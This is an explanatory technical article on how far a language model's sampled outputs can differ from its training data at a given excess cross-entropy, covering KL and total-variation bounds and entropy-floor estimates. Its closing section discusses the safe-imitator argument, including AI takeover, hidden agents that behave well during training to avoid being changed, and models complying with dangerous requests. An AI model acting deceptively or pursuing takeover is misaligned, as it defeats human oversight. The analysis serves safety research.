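# What Near-Optimal Cross-Entropy Guarantees About Generated Behavior

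## What cross-entropy measures and what "near-optimal" means

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of it. Developers train the model on a large body of existing text, adjusting it until it gives high probability to whatever came next. To generate new text, they repeatedly draw a next piece at random according to the model's probabilities and append it. The training score, called cross-entropy, is computed on text that other people wrote, but users see text or actions that the model generated. How much a low score guarantees about the generated text depends on how far the score is above the lowest value any model could reach, and is established partly by proof and partly by measurement.

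### Tokens and trajectories

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which in many open models holds between 50,000 and 150,000 entries. English text runs to four or five characters per token. Given the text so far, or prefix, a model returns a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The chance that the loop generates one particular sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step:

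Q(x₁x₂x₃…) = Q(x₁) · Q(x₂ | x₁) · Q(x₃ | x₁x₂) · …

A special end-of-sequence token, which has its own probability at every step, stops the loop. Including this token doesn't guarantee that every sequence ends. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a coin whose first toss is fair. After heads, every later toss is heads. After tails, each further step is either another tails or the end, with equal probability. The probabilities at each step sum to one, but finite sequences have only half of the total probability, and the other half goes to the endless sequence of heads. Setting a maximum length removes the problem.

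A model that only predicts single tokens also defines a probability distribution, Q, over complete outputs, called trajectories, each T tokens long. The training sequences come from a distribution P. This is an idealization in which the writings of the demonstrator (the person or process whose behavior the data records) are random draws, with a definite probability for each way a text might continue. When the model acts as an agent, a trajectory also contains observations supplied by the environment, such as an error message from a program the agent ran. If the environment responds in the same way to the demonstrator and to the model, each observation has the same probability under P and Q given the trajectory so far, and these probabilities cancel from any ratio between the two.

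### Cross-entropy, entropy and excess loss

The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss is 0 for a token given probability 1, 0.69 nats for probability 0.5, and 4.6 nats for probability 0.01. Cross-entropy, or log loss, is the average of this loss over text from P.

Fix one prefix, and write P(x) and Q(x) for the true and the model's probability of next token x. Since ln 1/Q(x) = ln 1/P(x) + ln P(x)/Q(x), averaging over x drawn from P gives

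Σ P(x) ln 1/Q(x) = Σ P(x) ln 1/P(x) + Σ P(x) ln P(x)/Q(x).

The left side is the cross-entropy. The first sum on the right is the entropy of P, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows P exactly. The second sum is the KL divergence, KL(P||Q). It is never negative, because ln z ≤ z − 1 implies Σ P(x) ln Q(x)/P(x) ≤ Σ Q(x) − Σ P(x) ≤ 0, and it is zero only when Q equals P. The entropy is therefore the lowest possible cross-entropy, and the KL divergence is the excess loss that a better model could remove.

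The same loss can therefore include different amounts of excess. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use a well-known test sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader asked who feared violence is certain it was the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it excess. A model that gives even odds to a fair coin toss has the same loss but no excess, because the toss itself has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

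Excess loss is also the number of bits wasted by compressing text from P with a code designed for Q. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) calls a model δ-optimal if its cross-entropy over complete sequences is within δ bits of the entropy. It shows how to turn such a model into a compression scheme whose average output is at most δ + 2 bits longer than the entropy, which is the shortest average length possible.

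### The chain rule: from tokens to trajectories

Developers report loss per token, but a guarantee about what a model generates usually concerns whole trajectories. One identity connects the two. Both P and Q are products of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

ln P(trajectory)/Q(trajectory) = Σₜ ln P(xₜ | sₜ)/Q(xₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the prefix before token t. Now average both sides over trajectories drawn from P. The left side becomes KL(P||Q) for whole trajectories. In each term on the right, average first over the token xₜ with the prefix held fixed, which gives the KL divergence of the next-token distributions at that prefix, and then over prefixes:

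KL(P||Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(· | sₜ) || Q(· | sₜ) ) ], with each sₜ drawn from P.

The excess loss of a trajectory is exactly the sum of its per-token excesses, even when the tokens depend on each other. If every trajectory has T tokens and the average excess per token is e, the total is K = eT.

The prefixes in the sum come from P, the data distribution. When a model generates text, each prefix after the prompt consists of the model's own earlier output. If a prefix never occurs in the data, it has weight zero in the sum, however bad the model's predictions are there.

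A small excess per token can become large over a whole sequence, because K is the excess multiplied by T. If e = 0.05 nats per token, the model Q gives the correct next token about 5% less probability than P does, on a geometric average. Over 1,000 tokens, K is 50 nats. For compression, this adds only about 72 bits, or nine bytes, to a text whose entropy might be 1,500 nats. But it also means that Q gives a trajectory from the data exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, times less probability than P does, again on a geometric average. Reducing K to 1 nat at this length would require an excess of 0.001 nats per token. Determining how a given K limits the probability of any one event requires a separate bound.

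### Two meanings of "near-optimal"

"Nearly optimal" can mean that a model's loss is only slightly above the entropy of the data. In that case Q is close to P in KL divergence, which is a strong, global property.

The other meaning is local optimality, where no simple adjustment to the model's probabilities would noticeably lower the loss. A typical adjustment is changing the temperature, which makes all the model's predictions sharper or flatter by a common factor. Whether a model is locally optimal depends on which adjustments count as simple, so these must be specified. The definition doesn't involve P's entropy.

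A small excess loss implies local optimality, because no adjusted model can have a loss below the entropy. If the excess is e, no adjustment can reduce the loss by more than e. But a locally optimal model can still have a large excess loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) mentions a model that ignores the text so far and always predicts each token with its overall frequency in the corpus. Recalibrating this model gains nothing, because tokens to which it gives a 1% probability occur 1% of the time, but it uses none of the information in the context. In general, the excess loss is the sum of the calibration error and the information about the next token that the prefix contains but the prediction does not. An adjustment based only on the model's predictions can remove only the calibration error.

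Real models show the same gap between the two meanings. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections to the outputs of 45 open models without changing the models themselves. Each correction received only the predicted probabilities and was either a temperature, a separate scale and offset for every token, or a small neural network. On held-out texts, the corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34% in every case. This is evidence that calibration error is small, but it doesn't set an upper limit, because a better correction might find more. One of the 45 models, Qwen2.5-72B, had a loss of 0.395 nats per byte on the same texts, while a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, reached 0.334. At least 15% of the Qwen model's loss was therefore excess, even though recalibration could remove almost none of it.

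Bounds on how much generated text can differ from the data apply only when the excess cross-entropy is small, whereas several calibration results require only local optimality.

### Why the excess does not show on a loss curve

A loss curve plots the sum of the text's entropy and the model's excess loss, and the corpus alone is not enough to separate the two. Almost every long prefix occurs in the corpus only once, followed by one continuation, which gives almost no information about how probable the alternatives were. Arora and Goyal point out that estimating the entropy would require asking humans. Claude Shannon did this in 1951 by having people guess the next letter of a text, but his method gives only rough bounds on the entropy.

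A flat loss curve does not mean that the loss is near its floor. In the usual fits, the excess loss above the floor falls as a small power of model size and data, so ten times the parameters may only halve the part of the excess due to model size. The model's own entropy, the average uncertainty in its predictions, is not a substitute for the floor, because it equals the loss for any calibrated model, even one that ignores context.

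When two models are scored on the same text, the entropy cancels, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excesses. The worse model's excess is therefore at least that difference. An ensemble can provide the same kind of lower bound. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pooled the predictions of three 9.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds, and the pool's loss was 0.011 nats per byte below the members' average. That is about 0.053 nats per token, so the members' average excess was at least that of the worked example above. An upper bound is harder to get because it requires an estimate of the entropy.

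### Estimates of the entropy of text

The standard estimate comes from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the final losses of many training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of training tokens. As both grow without limit the last two terms vanish, and if models of this type could represent P exactly, the constant E would be the entropy per token. Otherwise E also contains whatever such models can never learn.

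In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for the study that produced the Chinchilla model, and their fit gave E = 1.69 nats per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the formula and obtained 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original team confirmed that their estimate was wrong for their data because their fitting program averaged the errors where it should have summed them, and so stopped too early. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the figure again and supports the reanalysis on a related point. Its confidence interval for β/(α + β), the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with the computing budget, is more than forty times wider than the one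 the 2022 paper reported.

The correction of 0.12 nats is more than twice the excess in the worked example. For a model of Chinchilla's size (70 billion parameters, with 20 training tokens per parameter), the first formula implies an excess of 0.23 nats per token and the second implies 0.16. Over 1,000 tokens, the excess is 227 nats by the first formula and 157 by the second.

Better fitting does not remove the ambiguity. A higher floor with a steeper approach can match the same runs as a lower floor with a shallower approach, which is roughly how the two Chinchilla fits differ. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched four published sets of training runs for all the curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, those curves gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that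 differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread came from poor optimization, but on synthetic data they found a 75-fold spread even among fits within 1% of the best possible. Estimating E requires extrapolating such curves further still, to their limit.

The newest estimate, from November 2026, is also by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. They scored open models on web text collected in August 2026, to limit overlap with training data, and fitted a common floor to five families of models. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, and floors from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted acceptably. The upper end is impossible, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached 0.334, so they cut the range off there. With one common tokenizer these texts average 4.7 bytes per token, which puts the floor at 1.49 nats per token, with a range of 1.22 to 1.57. (The Chinchilla values are for different text and different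 tokens, and are not comparable.) Subtracting the floor from each model's measured loss gives the excess K for 1,000 such tokens:

| Base model | Measured loss, nats per byte | K at the best-fitting floor, nats | K across the range of floors, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 366 | 289–634 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.366 | 227 | 150–495 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.353 | 166 | 89–434 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.340 | 108 | 31–376 |
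| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.334 | 77 | 0–345 |

The excess for the best model in the table could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 0.35 nats per token. The zero is an artifact of the cutoff. The range reflects only the choice of floor and does not account for errors from the small sample of 96 texts or from the form of the fitted law. An excess of 0.05 falls within this range, but nobody has shown that any large model has an excess that small.

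The floor also changes with the amount of preceding text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the loss per character of four models on web text as the context grew. The loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters with no sign of a plateau, though for poetry it seemed to level off. Shannon had thought the plateau began near 100 characters. The curves are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, model the approach to the limit as a power of the context length. Their exponent for Wikipedia text is about 0.27, which means that each doubling of the context removes about 17% of the remaining distance. Their data cover contexts of a few tens of tokens. *Repeated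 Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that such slow convergence leaves the value of the limit an open question.

The floors in the table come from contexts of at most 1,024 tokens. The true entropy per token may be lower in a transcript of 100,000 tokens. If so, a model that fails to use the distant text would have a larger excess over that entropy than its loss on short passages suggests.

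## How far sampled text can differ from the data at a given excess loss

People who use a model usually care about some property of its output, such as whether a program compiles or an answer is correct. Formally, a property is an event A, the set of all trajectories that have it. The event has probability P(A) in the data and Q(A) in the model's samples, and the total excess loss K limits the difference between them.

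### The inequality for a single event

Imagine drawing a trajectory in two stages. The first stage settles only whether the trajectory belongs to A, and the second picks one trajectory from the group that remains. The chain rule holds for these two stages as it does for successive tokens, so K is the KL divergence of the yes/no outcome plus the average KL divergence of the second stage. The second part is never negative. Dropping it leaves

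kl(P(A), Q(A)) ≤ K,

where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which transforming the data can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) state it for a wide family of divergences in *Fano's inequality for random variables*. The inequality covers every event, including those nobody had in mind during training, however the model works and wherever in the text its errors lie. Suppose 90% of the programs in the data compile and K is 0.02 nats. Then kl(0.9, q) is at most 0.02 only for q between 0.83 and 0.95, so between 83% and 95% of the model's programs compile.

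If a prompt precedes the output, K is an average over prompts from the training distribution, as *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) shows. The divergence for a single prompt can be much larger than this average.

### Pinsker's bound and the Bretagnolle-Huber bound

No simple formula solves the event inequality for Q(A), so people usually replace it with a looser bound that is easier to use. Pinsker's bound is the best known. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof, which writes kl as an integral. For p greater than q,

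kl(p, q) = ∫ (p − x)/(x(1 − x)) dx ≥ 4 ∫ (p − x) dx = 2(p − q)²,

with both integrals running from q to p. The inequality holds because x(1 − x) never exceeds 1/4, and the case of p less than q works the same way. Combining this with the event inequality gives

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(K/2).

Because this bound holds for every event, it also limits the total variation distance, which is the largest such difference over all events. Pinsker's bound gives no information when K is above 2 nats, because √(K/2) is then greater than 1 and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

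A bound that Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published in 1978 stays below 1 for every finite K. Write d for the total variation distance. Adding up the smaller of P and Q over all trajectories gives 1 − d, and adding up the larger gives 1 + d. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of these two sums is at least (Σ √(PQ))². The sum Σ √(PQ) is the average of √(Q/P) under P, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which here is −K/2. Therefore 1 − d² ≥ e^(−K), or

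|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(1 − e^(−K)).

The sum Σ √(PQ) also defines the Hellinger distance, whose square is 2 − 2 Σ √(PQ). This square is at most 2 and, by the same argument, at most K.

Canonne shows that the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is at worst √2 times looser than Pinsker's. It becomes the tighter of the two when K exceeds about 1.6 nats. Neither is the tightest possible limit on total variation for a given K, which Koolen (2020) derives in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound* by reducing the problem to distributions over two outcomes. This leaves a one-dimensional minimization to solve numerically.

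### Scores instead of events

Many qualities are matters of degree, so suppose a grader gives each trajectory a score between 0 and 1. Gerchinovitz and colleagues extend the event inequality to average scores by drawing a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, independently of the trajectory, and letting A be the event that the score is at least the threshold. A trajectory with a score of 0.7 meets the threshold with probability 0.7, so the probability of A equals the average score. The threshold has the same distribution whether the trajectory comes from P or Q, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence. The average scores in the data and in the samples therefore satisfy the same inequality as P(A) and Q(A), and both bounds apply to them.

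*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar bound, in which the average score of the samples is lower than that of the data by at most the Hellinger distance. Its examples of scores include the coherence of a text and the correctness of a proof or program. The score must have a fixed range. For a score between −B and B, *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the limit B√(2K), which is Pinsker's bound multiplied by the width of the range. If the score is the amount of money an agent loses, and that amount has no upper limit, a small K does not limit the average loss.

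### What the bounds give in numbers

The table gives the bounds for four values of K. The last column uses the event inequality directly, for a task in which 90% of the trajectories in the data are correct.

| K, nats | Excess per token if T = 1,000 | Pinsker | Bretagnolle-Huber | Tightest possible | Lowest possible share of correct samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 88.6% |
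| 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 83.0% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 23.6% |
| 50 | 0.05 | no information | 1 − 10⁻²² | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² | practically 0 |

At an excess loss of 0.02 nats, the bounds are useful. At 1 nat, they still rule out complete failure, but not a fall from 90% correct to 24%. At 50 nats, Pinsker's bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, and the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is below 1 by only about 10⁻²².

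Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' data imply excess losses for real models that fall at the end of this table where the bounds are weakest. The best of those models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has an excess of 0.077 nats per token under the best-fitting floor. If the excess is spread evenly, Pinsker's bound reaches 1 after 26 tokens, about the length of a sentence. To guarantee that every probability stays within 10 percentage points, the total excess could be at most 0.02 nats, which is less than the excess on one token. The true floor could be higher and the excess smaller, but the excess would have to be dozens of times smaller for these bounds to restrict a page of text.

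Text can be good even when its total variation distance from the data is close to 1, because the distance accounts for every possible event, including ones that only a statistician would look for. Suppose a model imitates 1,000 tosses of a fair coin but makes each toss heads with probability 0.55. K is then about 5 nats, and the total variation distance is about 0.89. Someone who counts the heads can nearly always tell the two sources apart, even though the probability for each toss is off by only 0.05. A language model that slightly prefers "big" to "large" would differ from its data in the same harmless way. The bounds can't distinguish such a model from one whose K comes from a serious fault.

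### A model that emits junk 99% of the time

A deliberately bad model shows how serious the fault can be. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a mixture that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Before it generates anything, the model makes a random choice. With probability 1% it draws the whole trajectory from P, and with probability 99% it emits junk. For any trajectory x,

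Q(x) ≥ 0.01 P(x), so ln 1/Q(x) ≤ ln 1/P(x) + ln 100.

The total excess loss is therefore at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the trajectory is. Over 1,000 tokens, that averages at most 0.0046 nats per token.

Theis and colleagues were writing about image models, where the same arithmetic holds. For 32-by-32-pixel images, the log-likelihoods of competing models can differ by thousands of nats, so a penalty of 4.6 nats would hardly affect their ranking. The paper also considers the reverse case, mixing a poor model with a 99% component that reproduces training images. The mixture produces convincing samples almost every time, and its loss is again at most 4.6 nats higher than the poor model's.

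The small excess loss seems less strange once the mixture is written as a next-token predictor. At each step, its prediction is a weighted average of P's and the junk component's. The weight on P is the probability, given the prefix, that the trajectory came from P. This weight starts at 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99, and each new token multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probability P gave that token to the probability the junk component gave it.

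Suppose the junk consists of tokens picked uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, and P gives each actual token of a real text a probability of 1 in 20. Each real token then multiplies the odds in favor of P by 5,000, so the odds are about 50 to 1 after one token and about 250,000 to 1 after two. The excess loss is 4.59 nats on the first token, 0.02 on the second and almost nothing on the other 998. If the junk resembled real text more closely, the model would need more tokens to identify the source, but the total excess loss still couldn't exceed 4.6 nats.

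When the model generates text, the first token is junk 99% of the time. A junk prefix shifts the odds toward junk, so the model continues with junk until the end. The loss never includes these later predictions, because real text doesn't contain junk prefixes.

The event inequality permits exactly this much junk. If an event never occurs in the data, then P(A) = 0 and the inequality becomes −ln(1 − Q(A)) ≤ K, or Q(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−K). With K = ln 100 the limit is 99%. No better analysis could lower it, since the mixture reaches it. (For events that are merely rare in the data, the inequality gives a different limit, which matters most when their probability is tiny.)

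We have no reason to think training would produce this particular model, and a developer who read ten of its samples would notice the problem. The mixture is also harmless in some uses. Theis and colleagues point out that it would still fill in missing parts of an image well, because the visible part identifies the good component. In the language example, a prompt of two real tokens makes nearly every continuation good.

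A prompt gives no such protection if the junk can begin at any point. Braverman and colleagues describe a model that follows the true distribution but, at each of T steps, has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words. Its total excess loss is at most about 1 nat, or 0.001 nats per token at 1,000 tokens, yet about 63% of its samples switch at some point. The tightest possible bound at 1 nat is 66%, so this model is also close to the worst case for its loss.

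Developers could not recognize either model from an estimate of its excess loss, because the two Chinchilla estimates of the entropy differ by more than 25 times the 99% mixture's excess loss per token.

### Why omissions cost more than additions

Both examples depend on an asymmetry in KL(P||Q), which averages only over trajectories from the data distribution P. The divergence is infinite if the model Q gives probability zero to a trajectory that occurs in the data. Trajectories that the model generates but the data never contains have weight zero in the average, so they raise the loss only by taking probability away from real text.

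Suppose 1% of the training documents are poems. A model that reproduces everything else correctly but never writes a poem has an infinite K. A model that writes poems a hundred times too rarely has a K of at least 0.036 nats. A model that reproduces P in 99% of its samples and produces junk in the other 1% has a K of only 0.01 nats. The model without poems and the model with junk both have a total variation distance of 0.01 from P, but many users would mind the junk more.

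K gives an upper limit on how much the samples can differ from the data, but the actual difference can be far smaller, so a large K does not prove that the samples are bad. Theis and colleagues give the example of a lookup table that stores enough training images to generate convincing pictures but has a very poor log-likelihood on new ones.

The asymmetry makes no difference for a model that matches P exactly, because every reasonable measure of distance is then zero. It matters when the model can't represent P. Theis and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian, or bell curve, to data from a mixture of several. Minimizing KL divergence produced a broad curve that covered all of the data but also regions that contained none. Minimizing either of two other measures, one of them the symmetric Jensen-Shannon divergence, produced a narrower curve that fitted one cluster well and missed other parts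 of the data. KL(Q||P), which averages over the model's samples instead of the data, would heavily penalize samples that are improbable under P. But computing it requires each sample's probability under P, which nobody knows.

### Training on total variation instead

Some researchers have tried to replace log loss with an objective closer to total variation, which counts omissions and additions of the same size equally. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) compare the two objectives by their gradients, which determine how strongly each training example changes the model. Under log loss, an example's influence is inversely proportional to the probability the model gives it, so a corrupted example with very low probability under the model produces a very large update. Under total variation, the influence depends on P's probability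 instead and falls to zero once the model gives the example as much probability as P does, so the model can leave out rare, low-quality text.

An earlier method, from Kang and Hashimoto's *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020), removes such text by dropping a fixed fraction of the training examples, those with the highest loss, and applying log loss to the rest. The paper shows that the log loss on the remaining data, plus a small constant, limits how well an observer can distinguish samples from real text. In its toy example, Pinsker's bound on the untruncated loss gave a poor estimate, while truncation produced nearly the same model as minimizing total variation directly.

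Ji and colleagues keep all the data but reduce the weight of unlikely tokens. Their objective, TaiLr, multiplies the log loss of each token by q/(γ + (1 − γ)q), where q is the model's probability for that token. The weight is always 1 when γ is 0, which gives ordinary log loss, and it equals q when γ is 1.

They tested it where the true distribution was known, by training a small neural network on image captions, treating it as P, and sampling 10,000 sentences from it. They then trained two new networks on those sentences, one with log loss and one with TaiLr. On held-out sentences, the two had almost the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token), 22.6 for log loss and 22.4 for TaiLr, a difference of about 0.01 nats per token. When the original network scored the sentences they generated, the perplexities were 31.6 for log loss and 26.9 for TaiLr, a difference of 0.16 nats per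 token. Safe, repetitive sentences could also lower perplexity on this second test, but the TaiLr samples overlapped with each other less than the log-loss samples did. Two models with nearly equal losses can thus generate text of measurably different quality, even when, as here, neither was designed to show such a difference.

These objectives have several costs:

- Total variation over whole trajectories doesn't split into a sum over tokens as KL divergence does. Ji and colleagues therefore minimize an upper limit on it, the sum of the token-level distances on real prefixes.
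- The true next-token probabilities are unknown, and estimates based on the single token that follows each prefix are noisy when many continuations are plausible. Blending in the model's own predictions reduces the noise but biases the estimate.
- The setting of γ depends on the task. The best value was around 0.1 for translation and 0.00001 for stories, where results worsened quickly as γ approached 1. At 0.00001 the objective is almost ordinary log loss, since only tokens with probabilities near or below 1 in 100,000 lose much weight.
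- Ignoring unlikely text can mean ignoring good text. In the story experiment, loss truncation discarded long examples and the resulting model wrote stories that were too short. GOLD, another method that favors text the model already considers likely, lost much of its variety: 47% of its four-word sequences were distinct, against 84% for log loss.

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) likewise describes a version of GOLD as a reweighting that further promotes highly probable tokens. Log loss thus also protects variety by penalizing omissions, since a model trained on total variation could drop all the poems and increase its loss by only 0.01. TaiLr didn't show this loss of variety in the story experiment, and it did slightly better than log loss on translation and summarization. But Ji and colleagues used models far smaller than current ones, so their results don't establish that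 the gains would hold for larger models.

When no model in the trained class equals P (the misspecified case), a learner can in theory do better than minimizing log loss. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, finds a model whose squared Hellinger distance from P over whole trajectories is within a constant factor of the best in the class, plus an error that shrinks as the data grows. Minimizing log loss doesn't guarantee this. But the ρ-estimator is computationally impractical because it has to solve a min-max problem.

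The problem of unknown probabilities disappears when the target is itself a model. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates the distance between two models to within ε using on the order of n/ε² queries, where n is the output length, provided that both models' next-token probabilities are available. The method works even where the KL divergence is infinite, and the paper uses it to compare two programs that serve the same model. In a similar setting, *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) trains small additional output layers directly on total variation. These layers predict several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts or rejects the predictions, which speeds up generation. Even with known probabilities, computing the loss over a large vocabulary takes a lot of memory.

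## Outputs the data almost never contains

One long-standing proposal for making AI safe is to train it to copy careful people. If dangerous trajectories hardly ever occur in the data, and the model's distribution Q is close to the data distribution P, they should hardly ever occur in the model's output either. The event inequality, kl(P(A), Q(A)) ≤ K, determines how close Q has to be to P, and Q has to be far closer for rare events than for common ones.

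### The safe-imitator argument

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies the argument to the most extreme harm, an AI taking control and then allowing human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system trained to imitate humans that did both would be a very poor imitation, easy to tell apart from any human. The paper concludes that an advanced imitator would very likely not do this. A comment on David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe* makes a similar argument using a discriminator, a second model that tries to tell the imitator from the human. If the human never takes over the AI lab by force and the imitator would, a good discriminator could detect the difference.

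For a general harmful event A, the argument needs four premises:

1. The demonstrator never, or hardly ever, does the harmful thing, so P(A) is zero or tiny.
2. The model's total excess loss per trajectory, K, is small compared with the risk that people are willing to accept.
3. The prompts in use resemble the prompts in training.
4. The outputs are plain samples from the model.

If all four hold, Q(A) is acceptably small. K is an average over training prompts and describes only unaltered samples, so it gives no guarantee for unfamiliar prompts or for a model changed by further training. The argument can also fail on familiar prompts with unaltered samples if the demonstrator is not safe enough or K is not small enough.

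### How safe the demonstrator has to be

In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online post about this proposal, commenters worried that humans, and therefore imitations of them, might behave dangerously in extreme or unusual circumstances. A base model's training data also comes from many people, not all of them careful. It contains fraudulent emails, malware and threats, and a model with K = 0 would reproduce them at the rate they occur in the data.

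Training a model to imitate a narrower range of behavior would help. According to a comment on Krueger's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had by then stopped proposing to imitate humans in general. He wanted to break hard questions into very simple ones, so that a model would need to imitate only a small part of human behavior, which it might learn exactly.

How rare a fault needs to be depends on how often people use the model. Someone who sends 100 messages a day would take 27 years to send a million, so they might never see a fault that appears once in a million messages. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, the same fault would appear about 2,500 times a day. For it to appear less than once a year on average, its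 probability would have to be below about one in a trillion per message.

### Events the data never contains

If the demonstrator is perfectly safe, P(A) = 0 and the event inequality gives Q(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−K), the limit that the 99% junk model reached. For small K, this limit is almost equal to K. Keeping the limit below one in a million therefore requires a K of about 0.000001 nats, or a billionth of a nat per token over 1,000 tokens. At the best-fitting estimate of the entropy, the excess loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 0.077 nats per token, which is 77 million times too large. Nobody could tell from a model's loss whether it met this requirement, because estimates of the entropy are far too imprecise.

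If a model does the harmful thing once in a million trajectories and otherwise samples from P, its K is only one millionth of a nat. Cohen and Hutter's point that a dangerous imitator would be easy to distinguish from a human holds for one that is dangerous most of the time, but an observer would need on the order of a million samples to identify this model.

Whether training would produce such a model is a separate question, and Cohen and Hutter reply to several arguments that it might:

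- In 2016 Christiano described a predictor that considers many hypotheses about where its data comes from. In one of them, intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data. They could reproduce human behavior faithfully until a critical moment, then insert a mistake that serves their own interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would have to pick our world out of some range of possible worlds. A hypothesis that samples from that range directly, with no beings involved, is simpler, and a predictor should prefer it.
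- Krueger's concern is that human decisions come from planning. A learner that favors simple explanations might recover a planning process without the human limits, such as a limited time horizon, and so pursue its goals by means no human would use. Cohen and Hutter reply that unlimited planning is easy to distinguish from anything humans do. A model that acted like a human in most contexts and planned without limits in a few would be a cumbersome explanation of the data.
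- Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a trained network might contain an agent with other goals, which behaves well during training to avoid being changed. Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitation. Such an agent's only useful work in training would be to approve the output of a part that simulates humans. A constant could do that as well, so further training would tend to overwrite the agent. They don't regard this as a knockdown argument.

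Low loss can't settle these disputes, because each of the feared models would fit the data almost perfectly. The replies depend mainly on which explanation of the data is simplest and how training changes a network, and K doesn't measure either.

### How far rare events can grow or shrink

When an event is rare in the data but does occur, the event inequality gives both an upper and a lower limit on Q(A). The table lists these limits for K = 0.01 nats, which is far smaller than the excess of any model in the estimates above.

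| Probability in the data | Highest possible in the samples | Lowest possible in the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 74 | 1 in 60 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| never | 1 in 100 | 0 |

An event with a probability of one in a million in the data can thus become 10,000 times more common in the samples. Once P(A) is much smaller than K, the upper limit is close to K and barely depends on P(A). If a more careful demonstrator then made A a thousand times rarer in the data, the limit would barely fall unless K also fell.

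The lower limit shrinks much faster. For small P(A) it is roughly P(A) · exp(−1 − K/P(A)). Log loss penalizes omitting a behavior only when that behavior occurs. If a behavior appears in one trajectory in 1,000, making it 60,000 times less likely adds 11 nats of loss on that one trajectory. This raises the average loss by 0.011 nats, and giving the freed probability to everything else lowers it by 0.001.

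This matters for safeguards that are rarely needed. Suppose one training trajectory in 1,000 contains a dangerous request, and the demonstrator always refuses it. A model that matches the demonstrator everywhere else, but refuses this request with probability r, has K = 0.001 × ln(1/r). With K = 0.01, r can be as low as e^(−10), so the model might comply with all but about one in 22,000 of these requests.

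The inequality keeps an event's probability within a factor of two of its value in the data only if K is below about a fifth of that value. Halving the probability requires about 0.19 × P(A) nats, and doubling it requires about 0.31 × P(A).

### Harm with no upper limit

Bounds on average scores don't apply to harm with no upper limit. Suppose the worst trajectory does M units of harm and never occurs in the data. A model can still give it a probability of about K, so the average harm can be about K × M. If K = 0.01 and M = 1,000,000, the average harm can be about 10,000 units per trajectory.

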